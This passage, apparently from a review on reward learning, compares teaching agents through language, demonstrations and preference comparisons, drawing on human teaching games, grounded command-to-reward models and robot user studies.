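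The teachers could also have given more helpful demonstrations. In a second experiment with the same game, 75 percent of demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest score possible in that round, so most teachers simply played well. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked people to cross a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, and told some of them that another person would learn from watching. Those people moved differently from people who were only doing the task. Perhaps teachers in the coloured-shapes game, who had eight seconds, had too little time to adapt their play in this way.

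How much teachers may say or show also matters. The Santa Fe Institute's *sharing visual categories through language* describes a study by Moskvichev and co-authors. They found that words and examples taught visual categories equally well when teachers could prepare as much material as they liked, and that using both worked best. When the researchers set a tight limit, words were more reliable. This supports the idea that people need less material when they teach in words, although the examples were labelled pictures rather than demonstrations of a task.

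### When teacher and learner see different things

In the second experiment, Sumers and colleagues varied what the teacher could see. Half of the teachers had the same view as before. The others saw where the good and bad objects were but not their colour, shape or fill, so they knew which objects were good but not which words would express the rule. The experiment used only the two easier levels, and 284 pairs completed it.

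Hiding the features badly impaired teaching by message but not teaching by demonstration. The interaction between method and view had a coefficient of 0.34 (p < 0.001) in the regression on learners' accuracy. When the features were hidden, pairs who used messages scored worse over the whole game than pairs who used demonstrations, even with the simplest rule. Their teachers resorted to remarks such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which are useless in the next round because the objects have changed. One teacher spelled out the value of every object in every round. In general, these teachers wrote more than the others but conveyed less. A demonstrator only has to collect the good objects, and the learner can see what they look like.

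The researchers call colour, shape and fill "shared abstractions", meaning categories that both people can recognise and name. A message about a category covers objects that nobody has seen yet, whereas a learner who is shown a demonstration has to infer the category from particular objects. The compositional advantage that Roy claims for language therefore depends on the teacher and the learner sharing the same categories.

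The experimenters also asked everyone how difficult the game was. With the simplest rule, most people found it easy. With the middle rule, teachers and learners who used messages agreed that the game was easy when both could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't. In the demonstration groups, teachers found it easy and learners found it hard, whatever the teacher could see. These ratings don't support the claim that language demands less of the teacher than a full demonstration does. They suggest that language saves effort for the learner, which in reinforcement learning is a machine. But a demonstration in this game takes only eight seconds with the arrow keys, and the comparison might well be different for the people who struggled to steer Palan and colleagues' robot arm.

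Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had earlier found much the same pattern in *Show or Tell?*, using a game with a different kind of rule. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth zero and squares had negative values, and colour determined how many points a circle gained or a square lost. In some of the 164 pairs analysed, the teacher saw the objects' shapes and colours as well as their values, and in the others the teacher saw only the values. Another 111 people played alone. The highest possible total over ten rounds was 186 points.

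| Who played | Teacher saw features and values | Teacher saw values only |
|---|---|---|
| Learner taught by message | 100 | 59 |
| Learner taught by demonstration | 98 | 105 |
| Learner with no teacher | 59 (no teacher) | 59 (no teacher) |
| Player who saw the values directly | 168 (no teacher) | 168 (no teacher) |

On average, learners who received messages from teachers who couldn't see the features scored no better than people without a teacher. When teachers and learners saw the same features, messages and demonstrations worked equally well, whereas in the later experiment messages worked better for the more complex rules. This is probably because the rule here has a simple version that works fairly well, "take the circles", which demonstrations convey well. The rule about filled pink and hollow blue shapes has no such version, because no single feature predicts whether an object is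 good.

Sumers and colleagues used the learners' choices to estimate what each group had come to value. Learners who watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. Only learners whose teachers had a full view and wrote messages gave the right extra weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape. The messages were precise but often incomplete, since many teachers named the best objects at once and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never. A reward inferred from such messages would be accurate about what the teacher cares about most but vague about everything else.

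In both games the teacher lacked the features, whereas with robots the learner usually does, for example when a user mentions a chipped plate and the robot's reward model has no feature for it. The effect should be similar because teacher and learner have no common terms in either case, but neither experiment tested this.

People who interact repeatedly can invent terms they lack. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 pairs in which one person told the other how to rebuild scenes of two block towers. The same three towers recurred over twelve trials. Instructors first described the towers block by block, but soon wrote phrases like "upside down U". References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1, while accuracy improved from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pairs' vocabularies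 also diverged from one another over time. A reward model trained on descriptions from many strangers would lack the terms that one household invents, so some grounding data may have to come from the user.

### Agents that start without a language

Human teachers have years of practice with language, so results from these games can't separate the benefits of a message from those of a shared vocabulary. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed the shared vocabulary by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. In a game resembling the mushroom-picking trip, the teacher network is given the value of each colour and shape, and the student network has to pick the best of three objects. A language teacher sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, all meaningless at the start. A demonstration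 teacher instead shows the student which object the teacher would pick from each of two sets of three. Each pair trained together on 128,000 games.

The researchers made the game harder by increasing the number of colours and shapes from three of each to six of each, which raised the number of possible reward functions from 36 to 518,400. They trained the networks on 80 percent of these and tested them on the rest. With three colours and three shapes, both methods did about equally well on reward functions from training, but demonstration did better on new ones because the language pairs had fitted their symbols too closely to the few training examples. With four or more of each, language did better. Its results stayed nearly level, with a small drop at six, while the results for demonstration kept falling.

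Language did better than demonstrations when teachers could use up to five symbols or five demonstrations, even though it allowed fewer distinct signals. With four colours and four shapes, a teacher can send about 3 billion different messages but can choose from about 450 billion sets of demonstrations. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows very quickly as the game gets larger, while the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good", grows slowly.

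In another test, the teacher received less training. When it had seen only 5 percent of the possible reward functions, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught by language still did well above chance. In one run the language teacher used just two different messages. A choice between two messages carries at most one bit, the same as the answer to a comparison, so the amount of information can't explain how much the message helped. Each message seems to have stood for a broad pattern of good and bad features that applied to many choices. Demonstration may have failed simply because the network had to learn to select from hundreds of possible demonstrations using little data.

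The result for the easiest games is what one would expect if a vocabulary is worth the effort of developing only when there is enough to say. This result probably doesn't apply to people, who already have a vocabulary, and in the coloured-shapes game language was not worse even for the simplest rule. The networks' symbols are also language only in a limited sense, since they have no meaning outside those networks.

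A teacher can switch methods partway through. Sumers and colleagues propose starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting details in words. *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (2023) also arrived at demonstrations first and instructions later, in simulations with artificial agents. DemPref similarly starts with demonstrations but follows them with comparisons instead of words.

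### How people teach when they can write anything

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues let teachers write whatever they wanted. They recruited 104 pairs of crowd workers for a game with the same layout of 20 objects, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour showed whether it was good or bad, and its shape showed by how much. After each of ten rounds, the teacher sent the learner feedback by chat. This produced 1,040 messages, counting everything a teacher sent in a round as one message.

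The researchers distinguish three forms of feedback:

- Evaluative feedback judges what the learner just did, as in "Keep it up excellent".
- Imperative feedback says what the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better".
- Descriptive feedback says which features are good or bad, as in "I think Yellow is bad".

A classifier found evaluative feedback in 63 percent of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34 percent and imperative feedback in 6 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some rounds contained more than one form. Teachers described the features early on and switched to praise as their learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing the features.

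### Turning a message into reward weights

To learn from such messages, a program has to work out how positive each message is and what it is about. An off-the-shelf program for analysing social media posts supplies the sentiment, ζ, on a scale that the researchers stretched to run from −30 to +30. The subject of the message is represented by a list of target features, f, which gives the share of the message that concerns each feature. The shares add up to 1.

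How the program finds f depends on the form of the message. For a description, it takes the features the teacher names. For an evaluation, it takes the features of the objects the learner just collected, weighted by how many of each there were. For an imperative, it takes the features of the objects in the part of the screen the teacher refers to.

Bayesian linear regression then connects the two through the equation

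ζ = f · w + noise,

where w contains the reward weights, meaning how much the teacher values each feature. The program begins with the belief that every weight is around 0, with a variance of 25, and it assumes that the noise has a variance of 0.5. After each message it shifts the weights toward values that would explain the sentiment.

Take the message "The light-blue squares are high valued", which has a sentiment of +13. It is a description, so f is 1 for blue squares and 0 for everything else. The new estimate for blue squares is an average of the old estimate and the sentiment, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

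(0/25 + 13/0.5) / (1/25 + 1/0.5) = 26 / 2.04 ≈ 12.7.

The new variance is 1/2.04, or about 0.49, so the standard deviation drops from 5 to 0.7. One sentence has made the program nearly certain that blue squares are good and left its other beliefs unchanged. If the teacher had mistyped the colour, the program would have become just as certain about squares of the wrong colour.

Praise is harder to interpret. Suppose the learner next collects three blue squares and one pink triangle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of +17. Now f is 0.75 for blue squares and 0.25 for pink triangles. The program's current weights predict a sentiment of about 9.6, which is 7.4 too low. Because the program is already confident about the weight for blue squares, it raises that weight only to 13.9, but raises the weight for pink triangles from 0 to about 20. If the teacher was pleased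 about the squares and didn't care about the triangle, the new weight for pink triangles is wrong. Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way.

The researchers built three artificial learners:

- The literal learner works as just described.
- The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions. If a teacher mentions something without any detectable sentiment, as in "pink circles", it takes the remark as positive. It also lowers the weights of all features that a message leaves out.
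- The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the words and the learner's last trajectory, after training on the human games.

Another 148 people then each taught one of these learners live. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over all ten rounds, including the first, which took place before any teaching. Human learners had averaged 44.3%. The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8%, the neural network 35.0% and the literal learner 34.7%.

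The pragmatic learner came close to human performance with two simple assumptions and no large language model. Human learners, unlike the programs, saw their score after each round, but some of them ignored their teachers, so the comparison isn't quite fair in either direction. The assumption about features left out is as risky as assuming that unnamed types are bad, but it worked here, presumably because the teachers could see every object and their bonus depended on the learner's score.

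### Few instructions, and no rankings

If people rarely give instructions when they are free to write anything, a system that accepts only instructions misses most of what they would say. The crowd workers' instructions were also the least useful form of feedback. When the researchers gave the pragmatic learner only one form of feedback from the corpus and tested it on 100 new levels, it scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with imperatives. The simulated guides on the mushroom trip also switched to descriptions when their advice had to stay useful over time.

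Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, observed a similar preference in a different task. A teacher studied 50 pictures of invented creatures to learn which belonged to a species, then explained the species to a student in a free two-way chat. Most of the teachers' messages about the species used general statements ("they have saber teeth") or quantifiers ("all morseths have long whiskers") rather than telling students what to click on, which they could also have done. The students had seen no labelled pictures, but they were 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers on new pictures. They also spent 57 seconds less on the chat than the teachers had spent on the pictures, though the teachers had to click on all 50 and so may have taken longer than they needed to learn the species.

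However, the low share of imperatives is partly a product of the game. Teachers wrote after each round was over, when a command could no longer affect it, and the next round had different objects, so the command would not have applied there either. Sumers and colleagues add that spelling out the best trajectory is harder than describing desirable features. Someone who wants a robot to bring a cup has no reason to describe the value of cups. The 6 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people would instruct a household robot, but it does weaken the case for using instructions to teach lasting preferences.

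The 63 percent figure for evaluations also complicates the argument for language. "Good job" only rates the learner's last attempt, as a thumbs-up button would. Language adds precision and scope mainly through descriptions, which appeared in about a third of the rounds.

No participant in these studies ranked two attempts, so the studies provide no evidence on whether language needs fewer inputs than rankings. The coloured-shapes game would suit such a test. Its rules cover eight types of object, so a perfect teacher needs to answer eight well-chosen comparisons. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, that takes about half a minute, or as long as four demonstrations. On the simplest rules, comparisons could well beat the messages.

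### Teachers without training

All these teachers were members of the public who had signed up for small paid tasks online. Sumers and colleagues gave them no format to follow and kept all their messages, even from teachers who misunderstood the game or wrote about something else. The programs still learned from live teachers, which is good evidence that ordinary people can convey a reward in their own words after a few minutes of practice. However, the participants had to be comfortable enough with computers to find such work, and nobody reported how many had a technical background. The researchers say only that verbal feedback could make such agents accessible to people with disabilities or less formal training in computer science.

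The researchers took over much of the technical work from the user. They labelled 685 messages from pilot studies to train the classifier and wrote lists of synonyms so that the program would recognise "magenta" and "violet" as names for the same colour. This was feasible because they had picked shapes and colours that are easy to name. Untrained teachers vary more when names are less obvious. One of Chopra and colleagues' teachers described bugs without wings as "like a worm", and the students of such teachers did noticeably worse.

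The researchers also used synonyms to create more training examples for the neural network, but it still had trouble with unusual phrasing, especially descriptions of what was bad. It did better on messages from many teachers than when it learned from one person, whose habits might be peculiar. An average over many users can therefore hide poor performance for some of them.

Large language models now do much of this interpretation. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online played simple video games without knowing the rules and then wrote advice for the next player. The advice cut the median number of lives needed from 4 to 2.25 for people, and from 2.5 to 1.25 for a program that used a language model to estimate which rules would have led someone to write that advice. About 11 percent of the messages contained errors. In one game, a person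 and a program that had received a false warning about green blocks avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. The program learned the rules of the game as well as its goal, so its gains don't come from specifying the reward alone.

Language was no more accessible than demonstration in any of these games. The demonstrators came from the same pool of crowd workers as the people who wrote messages, needed no more training, and mostly played perfectly.

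### Physical tasks

The games are tidy largely because they use a short list of features that everyone can see and name. On a real dinner table, someone first has to decide which features matter, such as a cup's weight, its distance from the edge, or whether it belongs to a guest. Many such features have no agreed name, and a camera can't detect all of them. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between messages and demonstrations may differ for physical skills, since teachers of dance, sport, cooking and surgery demonstrate a great deal despite having large specialised vocabularies.

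Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested one such skill. They taught 71 students to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint, using speech alone, gesture alone, both or neither. Students who heard only speech produced 3.3 usable flakes on average, compared with 5.8 for gesture, 5.6 for both and 4.3 for no instruction. On all four measures of skill, speech alone did worse than gesture alone and no better than no instruction. Adding speech to gesture did not significantly improve results. Findings in this field vary. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech with 30 novices. According to Sumers and colleagues, Lombao's team credits language with conveying concepts such as which surface to strike. The video-game results fit the first study better, since Colas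 and colleagues found that advice helped people least in games that mainly required fast reactions and precise control.

Experiments on teaching physical skills are weaker evidence against language instructions than they might seem, because a reinforcement learning agent learns its own movements by trial and error. A person teaching stone knapping has to convey how to strike, but the user of a robot may only have to say what a good flake looks like. Words are more likely to fall short when the user also cares how the movement is done, such as how gently the robot hands someone a full cup.

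## Simulation experiments that learn rewards from commands

Unlike the people in these games, a robot has to learn word meanings from data before anyone can specify a reward by talking to it. Since 2014, several research groups have trained simulated agents to learn these meanings. Their experiments test the claim that language suits tasks built from objects and relations. If an agent has learned "move the cup to the bed" and "move the pan to the sink", researchers can check whether it can also carry out "move the cup to the sink". The experiments also indicate how much data an agent needs before one sentence is enough to specify a reward.

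### Rewards built from named objects

Many early systems translated a command straight into a sequence of robot actions, which often suited only one situation. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) translated commands into reward functions instead and left the robot to plan its own actions. Their system learned from commands paired with demonstrations of how to carry them out. An earlier version, in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), learned the meanings of individual words from such pairs, and the researchers tested it on commands they gathered in a user study.

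The robot's world was a grid of coloured rooms containing objects that it could push. Programmers listed the types of object, their attributes and the possible relations between them beforehand. One relation, blockInRoom, is true when a particular block is inside a particular room, and the reward is 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. A statistical model of the kind used to translate between human languages matches words to these symbols, so "Take the block to the blue room" becomes

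blockInRoom(block0, roomIsBlue).

A separate step then looks up which room is blue in the current building. Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) explain in *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* that this step matters because a system that learned "blue room" as a name for room 1 would fail in any building where room 1 was a different colour.

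The symbols made the reward exact. Because the reward described a result and not the movements needed to reach it, MacGlashan and colleagues could use the learned commands in new environments and on a robot with different actions. But users could ask only for what the programmers had foreseen. If someone wanted the chipped cups kept apart, a programmer would have had to add "chipped" to the list of attributes. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), which describes a later system of the same type, explicitly assumes that the full set of possible reward functions is known in advance. These systems handled objects and relations well largely because people had already defined them.

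Even with such symbols, a system does not automatically interpret new combinations correctly. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a network which treats each complete reward as a single label will never predict a pairing that was absent from its training data, even if both parts appeared there separately. With ten objects and six rooms, for example, there are 60 commands of the form "take this object to that room", and such a network needs examples of all 60. A network that predicts the object and the room separately could in principle learn from as few as ten commands, provided they mention every object and every room at least once. Arumugam and colleagues split their network this way and report that it could interpret combinations absent from its training data.

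### Learning the reward from images

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu et al. (2019) replaced the hand-built symbols with a neural network that scores what the agent sees. They argue that rewards should carry over to new places better than policies do. For the command "go to the fruit bowl", the reward can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy has to produce a different route in each one.

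The agent moved through simulated houses by stepping forward, turning left or right, and picking up or dropping an object. A simple grammar generated all the commands, which had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". There were 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, with 14 kinds of object.

The reward model has two branches. One turns the command into a list of 32 numbers. The other turns each of four small images, which show the view to the north, south, east and west, into a list of the same length and adds the four lists together. The model multiplies the two branches' lists number by number, so that the command can strengthen some visual features and suppress others, and a final layer turns the products into a reward. The images are easier to interpret than a camera's because each comes with labels for 61 classes of object and surface. The network has to learn which label goes with the word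 "cup" and what counts as success, but not what a cup looks like.

Training used inverse reinforcement learning with the maximum-entropy assumption. At each step the algorithm changes the network's parameters in the direction

Σ ( ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_r(s, a) ) ∇r(o, a, ℓ),

where ρ_D is how often the demonstrations visit state s and take action a, ρ_r is how often the best policy under the current reward does so, o is what the agent sees in that state, and ℓ is the command. The gradient ∇r is the change in parameters that would raise the reward there.

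Suppose demonstrations of "go to the cup" spend 30 percent of their time beside the cup and 5 percent beside a lamp. If the best policy under the current reward spends 10 percent beside the cup and 25 percent beside the lamp, the update raises the reward for the view of the cup and lowers it for the view of the lamp. The updates stop once the policy visits each place as often as the demonstrations do. The same network computes the reward for every command, so a correction for one cup in one house also affects the reward for cups elsewhere.

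ρ_r is hard to compute because finding the best policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem at every update. Fu and colleagues avoided this by dividing each house into a grid and giving the algorithm a complete map, from which it could calculate the best policy exactly. The finished reward model takes only images, an action and a command as input, so it doesn't need a map.

### New combinations and new houses

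The researchers trained the model on 1,004 tasks and kept two other groups for testing. The first group had 236 tasks, which used the same houses as training but new combinations of objects and locations. The second had 173 tasks, set in houses absent from training. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when the researchers also used the exact solver to find its policy at test time.

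| What the system learned | Training tasks | New combinations | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy copied from optimal behaviour | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| A reward inferred from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| A reward fitted directly to the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The model in the last row is an upper bound, or oracle, because it uses the true reward, which is not available when a reward has to be learned. Even this model failed on a third of the tasks in new houses.

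New combinations of words were probably not the main difficulty. On "move X to Y" tasks, the success rate of the inferred reward fell from 63.8 to 56.7 percent when the combination was new, but to 32.1 percent in new houses. On "go to X" tasks, where the command has just one part to fill in, it fell from 69.7 to 47.8 percent without any change of house. Another difficulty was identifying when a task was finished. A common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down, the sort of mistake people make when they write rewards by hand.

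The copied policy did worse on every set of tasks, although it learned from the exact probabilities of the best actions rather than from a few demonstrations. But the comparison is uneven because, in a new house, the copied policy had to act on what it saw, while the exact solver planned a route from a full map.

When Fu and colleagues removed the map and had the agent learn by trial and error, its success rate with the inferred reward dropped to about 8 percent on all three sets of tasks, no better than the copied policy's rate in new houses. The oracle's success rate also fell, to between 7.5 and 9.2 percent, so most of the drop must have come from the difficulty of finding a distant reward by chance.

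The researchers then added a shaping bonus based on how promising the agent's position was. With this bonus, the oracle reward recovered to between 55 and 59 percent, but the inferred reward reached only 13 to 15 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that inferred rewards contain many small false peaks. An exact solver ignores these because it can find the much larger reward at the goal, whereas an agent learning by trial and error may never reach the goal and so follows the false peaks. The 36.4 percent in new houses therefore shows that the model had learned a good deal about what the commands meant, but its rewards were still of little use for ordinary reinforcement learning.

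### The demonstrations behind the words

Fu and colleagues used ten demonstrations for each training task, or about 10,000 in all. A program produced them by computing the best behaviour under the true reward, which the researchers had written. Outside a simulation, people would have to give the demonstrations, which would take about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. This is roughly the same as the estimate for the descriptions that Goyal and colleagues collected.

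This weakens the contrast between language and demonstrations, because a language-conditioned reward may itself need demonstrations, and these systems needed many. MacGlashan and colleagues also learned word meanings from demonstrations, which they considered an appealing way for people without a technical background to train a robot. Language allowed demonstrations of some tasks to be used for others, but someone still has to provide them unless a pretrained model already grounds the language.

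The results allow a rough comparison of commands with demonstrations. On tasks where the reward model had both the command and ten demonstrations, the agent succeeded 66.9 percent of the time. On new combinations in the same houses, where it had only the command, it succeeded 51.9 percent of the time. One command thus provided most of the benefit of ten demonstrations, provided that the model had already learned from 10,000. Each new task saves ten demonstrations, so the savings would match the initial 10,000 after about a thousand new tasks, though with a lower success rate. A reward trained on a single task might have made better use of its ten demonstrations, so the comparison may overstate how well commands work relative to demonstrations.

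### Examples of finished tasks

A command such as "put the red circle above the blue square" describes only the result, whereas a demonstration shows every step. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* therefore trains its reward model on instructions paired with pictures of the finished task. The method is called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples).

The reward model is a classifier, or discriminator, that estimates the probability D(c, s) that state s completes instruction c. It is trained on a fixed collection of successful examples and on failure examples taken from states the agent recently reached while trying to follow instructions. The agent receives a reward of 1 when D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The classifier and the policy improve together.

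Once the agent becomes competent, many of its own states complete the instruction, so using them all as examples of failure teaches the classifier to reject correct states. The researchers therefore sorted these states by the classifier's score, discarded the top 75 percent, and used only the rest as failures. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

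The main test took place on a grid of five by five squares, with blocks in three shapes and three colours. Each of the 990 possible instructions asked the agent to put one block next to another on a particular side, or to move next to a block. The agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward. When the researchers withheld a tenth of the instructions from training, the agent did just as well on those as on the others.

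This is stronger evidence for composition than the experiment in simulated houses, but the designers had made the problem easier. Instructions were formal expressions with nested brackets, not English sentences. The network used for most of the experiments, including the one with withheld instructions, built a tree of small modules to match the brackets, with a module for each symbol, such as "red" or "circle". The grammar was therefore built in, and the network had to learn what twelve symbols meant. A simpler network that took the instruction as a plain sequence still achieved 97.5 percent, which suggests that the built-in grammar helped but was not essential for instructions of this kind.

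With twelve symbols to learn, the agent needed 8,000 examples to succeed more than half the time and about 130,000 for the best results, or 131 for every possible instruction. If it had already known the twelve meanings and only had to match each to its symbol, about 29 bits of information would have been enough. It must have used most of the data to learn from pixels what a circle is, or what it means for one block to be north of another. The counts in the theory of teaching exclude this learning because they assume the learner can already tell the features apart.

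In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes, including the L-like shape. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for this task. It had only 36 instructions, but about 390 million states satisfied them. After training on 100,000 examples, the agent built the right arrangement in 58 percent of 200 trials, which the researchers judged by eye. It succeeded in 92 percent of trials with four blocks, but in only 24 percent when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

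The learned reward could also remain useful after the environment changed. When the researchers made red squares immovable, the agent's success rate on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 percent. Further training with the unchanged reward model raised it to 69 percent. The instructions still meant the same thing even though the agent needed a new way to carry them out, as Fu and colleagues would expect.

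The method performed much worse in their simulated houses. Agents trained with it completed 18 percent of the training tasks and 15 percent of those in new houses, and they never moved an object to its destination. Fu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning a reward while a trial-and-error learner is still searching for a policy. Pictures of finished tasks are probably easier to collect than full demonstrations, since people could label existing images, but these results suggest they work best in small, fully visible worlds.

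### Sentences that people wrote

Goyal and colleagues trained their network on sentences typed by online workers, such as "climbling down the ladder" and "ladder dwon and running this away". Unlike commands generated from a grammar, these sentences contain spelling mistakes and can use different words for the same thing. The researchers created mismatched examples by pairing a sentence with actions from a different clip or with random actions. They took the training clips from 14 of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge and kept the other ten for validation and testing.

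They then set 15 tasks, each requiring the agent to get from one fixed position to another. Three workers described each task, and the agent trained ten times with each description. After 500,000 steps, agents with the language bonus had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it, an increase of 69 percent, although the paper reports 60 percent. The bonus significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks and slowed it on one.

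Small differences in wording could determine whether the bonus helped. For one task, two workers mentioned going left and then down the ladder, and both descriptions sped up learning. The third worker left out the ladder, so the bonus discouraged the agent from moving down, and learning was not significantly faster. Descriptions containing "jump" were also unreliable. People used the word for three actions (jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right), and the network did not reliably identify the intended one.

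The workers' sentences helped even with the spelling mistakes left in, but these gains are not evidence that language captures objects and relations. The network receives only action frequencies, so it can't distinguish "jump, then go left" from "go left, then jump", and the word "ladder" can't direct the agent towards a ladder. Goyal and colleagues list both limitations.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2021) combined instructions written by people with a learned reward that depends on what the agent sees. The dataset had 7,189 routes through 3D models of 90 real buildings, with three instructions per route, averaging 29 words each. They trained on 14,025 of these instructions, paired with their routes. An attempt counted as a success if the agent stopped within three metres of the right place.

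| Method | Familiar buildings (%) | New buildings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| Fu and colleagues' method without the exact solver | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| Zhou and Small, basic version | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| Zhou and Small, with machine-written instructions | 53.0 | 35.7 |

Here the copied policy beat Fu and colleagues' method, reversing the result from the simulated houses. One reason is that the exact solver could no longer be used, because it needs a small grid and a complete map. Another may be that these instructions describe a route step by step. Fu and colleagues had avoided such instructions because they leave the agent little to plan, which makes copying easier. A learned reward thus seems most useful when the command states a goal and the agent can work out how to reach it.

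Zhou and Small's full method uses a second network that learns to describe routes in words. The network writes two more instructions for every route in the training data and describes the routes the agent takes by itself, including the wrong ones. A failed attempt to reach the kitchen may be a good example of "walk past the stairs and stop at the sofa", so the reward model can still learn from it.

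However, the reward model had to learn from these extra instructions. When the researchers used them only to give the agent more goals to practise on, success in familiar buildings fell from 44.9 to 39.9 percent, because the reward model gave poor scores for wording that was not in its training data. When they used the instructions in all three ways, success rose to 53 percent.

The same idea reduces the need for new human data. In new buildings, the agent collected 15,000 routes, the second network described them, and training continued on these pairs without further instructions or demonstrations from people. Success in new buildings increased from 35.7 to 49.1 percent. The agent had to explore those buildings for another million steps, but this usually costs less than collecting more data from people.

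### Do comparisons teach less?

None of these experiments used preference comparisons either. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* studies comparisons and five other kinds of input: ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. A computer with access to the true reward generated all six kinds. The tests covered six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot arm and three driving tasks.

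For each task, the researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of input, using 10,000 items per model, and then trained agents on the resulting rewards. Other kinds of input matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Descriptions were also more robust to errors added to the inputs than ratings or comparisons were.

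The "descriptions" in this experiment contain no words, so the result supports the case for language less than it first appears to. The computer sorts pairs of states and actions into groups of similar cases, averages each group, and attaches the group's average true reward. For a simulated runner, one description is a list of joint positions, speeds and motor commands, plus a number for how good they are. No person could supply 10,000 of these, and the paper acknowledges that collecting descriptive feedback from people would be difficult. Like the descriptions in the mushroom game, these give values to features, but they leave out everything that makes language easy for people and hard for machines.

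Equal numbers of items also don't provide equal amounts of information. A comparison that does not allow ties carries at most one bit and a rating at most 3.3 bits, while an exact average reward can carry many more. Comparisons did surprisingly well despite this disadvantage, which may be due to the number of items. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human comparisons to come close to the true reward on similar simulated robots, so with 10,000 there may have been little left to learn. A test of sample efficiency would have to compare the methods at a few dozen or a few hundred items, where differences in information per item should matter most.

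The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward did not reliably predict the agent's performance. For a simulated four-legged robot, the learned rewards followed the true reward closely, but the agent did badly. For a simulated humanoid, the agreement was weaker, but the agent came close to expert performance. Fu and colleagues had the same problem when their inferred rewards worked with an exact solver but failed in ordinary training. Counting how many bits an input reveals about the reward therefore does not show whether an agent can learn from the resulting reward, which also matters.

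### Scripted commands and simulated teachers

Scripted commands have an important advantage over human sentences for testing composition. Because a grammar generates every command, the researchers know exactly which combinations the agent has never seen. They can withhold commands that pair "cup" with "sink" while keeping plenty of examples of each word. Results on the withheld combinations give good evidence that a reward model can recombine familiar words, at least when each word has one meaning and the sentences take only a few forms.

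Ordinary wording can be much harder for a network to interpret than scripted commands. Arumugam and colleagues showed online workers videos of ten tasks in the world of coloured rooms and asked for commands at three levels of detail, from "go to the green room" to single steps. A network trained and tested on the most general commands chose the right reward 88 percent of the time. When people described equivalent tasks step by step, the same network was right only 14 percent of the time. Training on all three levels together brought accuracy to 80 percent, so the problem was a lack of varied examples rather than a limit on what networks can learn. An experiment with commands scripted at one level of detail would not have revealed this problem.

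People understood the task well enough that the researchers removed fewer than 30 commands for obvious misunderstanding and kept 3,047. As with Goyal and colleagues' descriptions, untrained people managed the writing, and interpreting what they wrote was the harder task for the system.

Simulated teachers have access to the true reward, don't get tired, and can give a demonstration as easily as a comparison. Experiments with them can estimate what an agent could learn from good input. This helps rule methods out, because a reward model that fails with 10,000 perfect demonstrations is unlikely to succeed with the same number of clumsy ones. Success is harder to interpret, because people's mistakes may not resemble the random errors added in simulation. These experiments also can't show whether writing an instruction takes a person less effort than steering a robot through the task or choosing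 between two of its attempts.

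## User studies on robots: written feedback against preference choices

To compare the effort and efficiency of language and preference choices, people need to teach the same robot in both ways. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had ten people teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon, once by choosing between pairs of attempts and once by typing remarks about single attempts, such as "move faster". In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a way for the robot to choose which attempts to show.

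These remarks are relative instructions. "Move farther from the stove" specifies how the robot's next attempt should differ from the one the person just watched, but not how far from the stove the robot should stay.

### From a remark to a comparison

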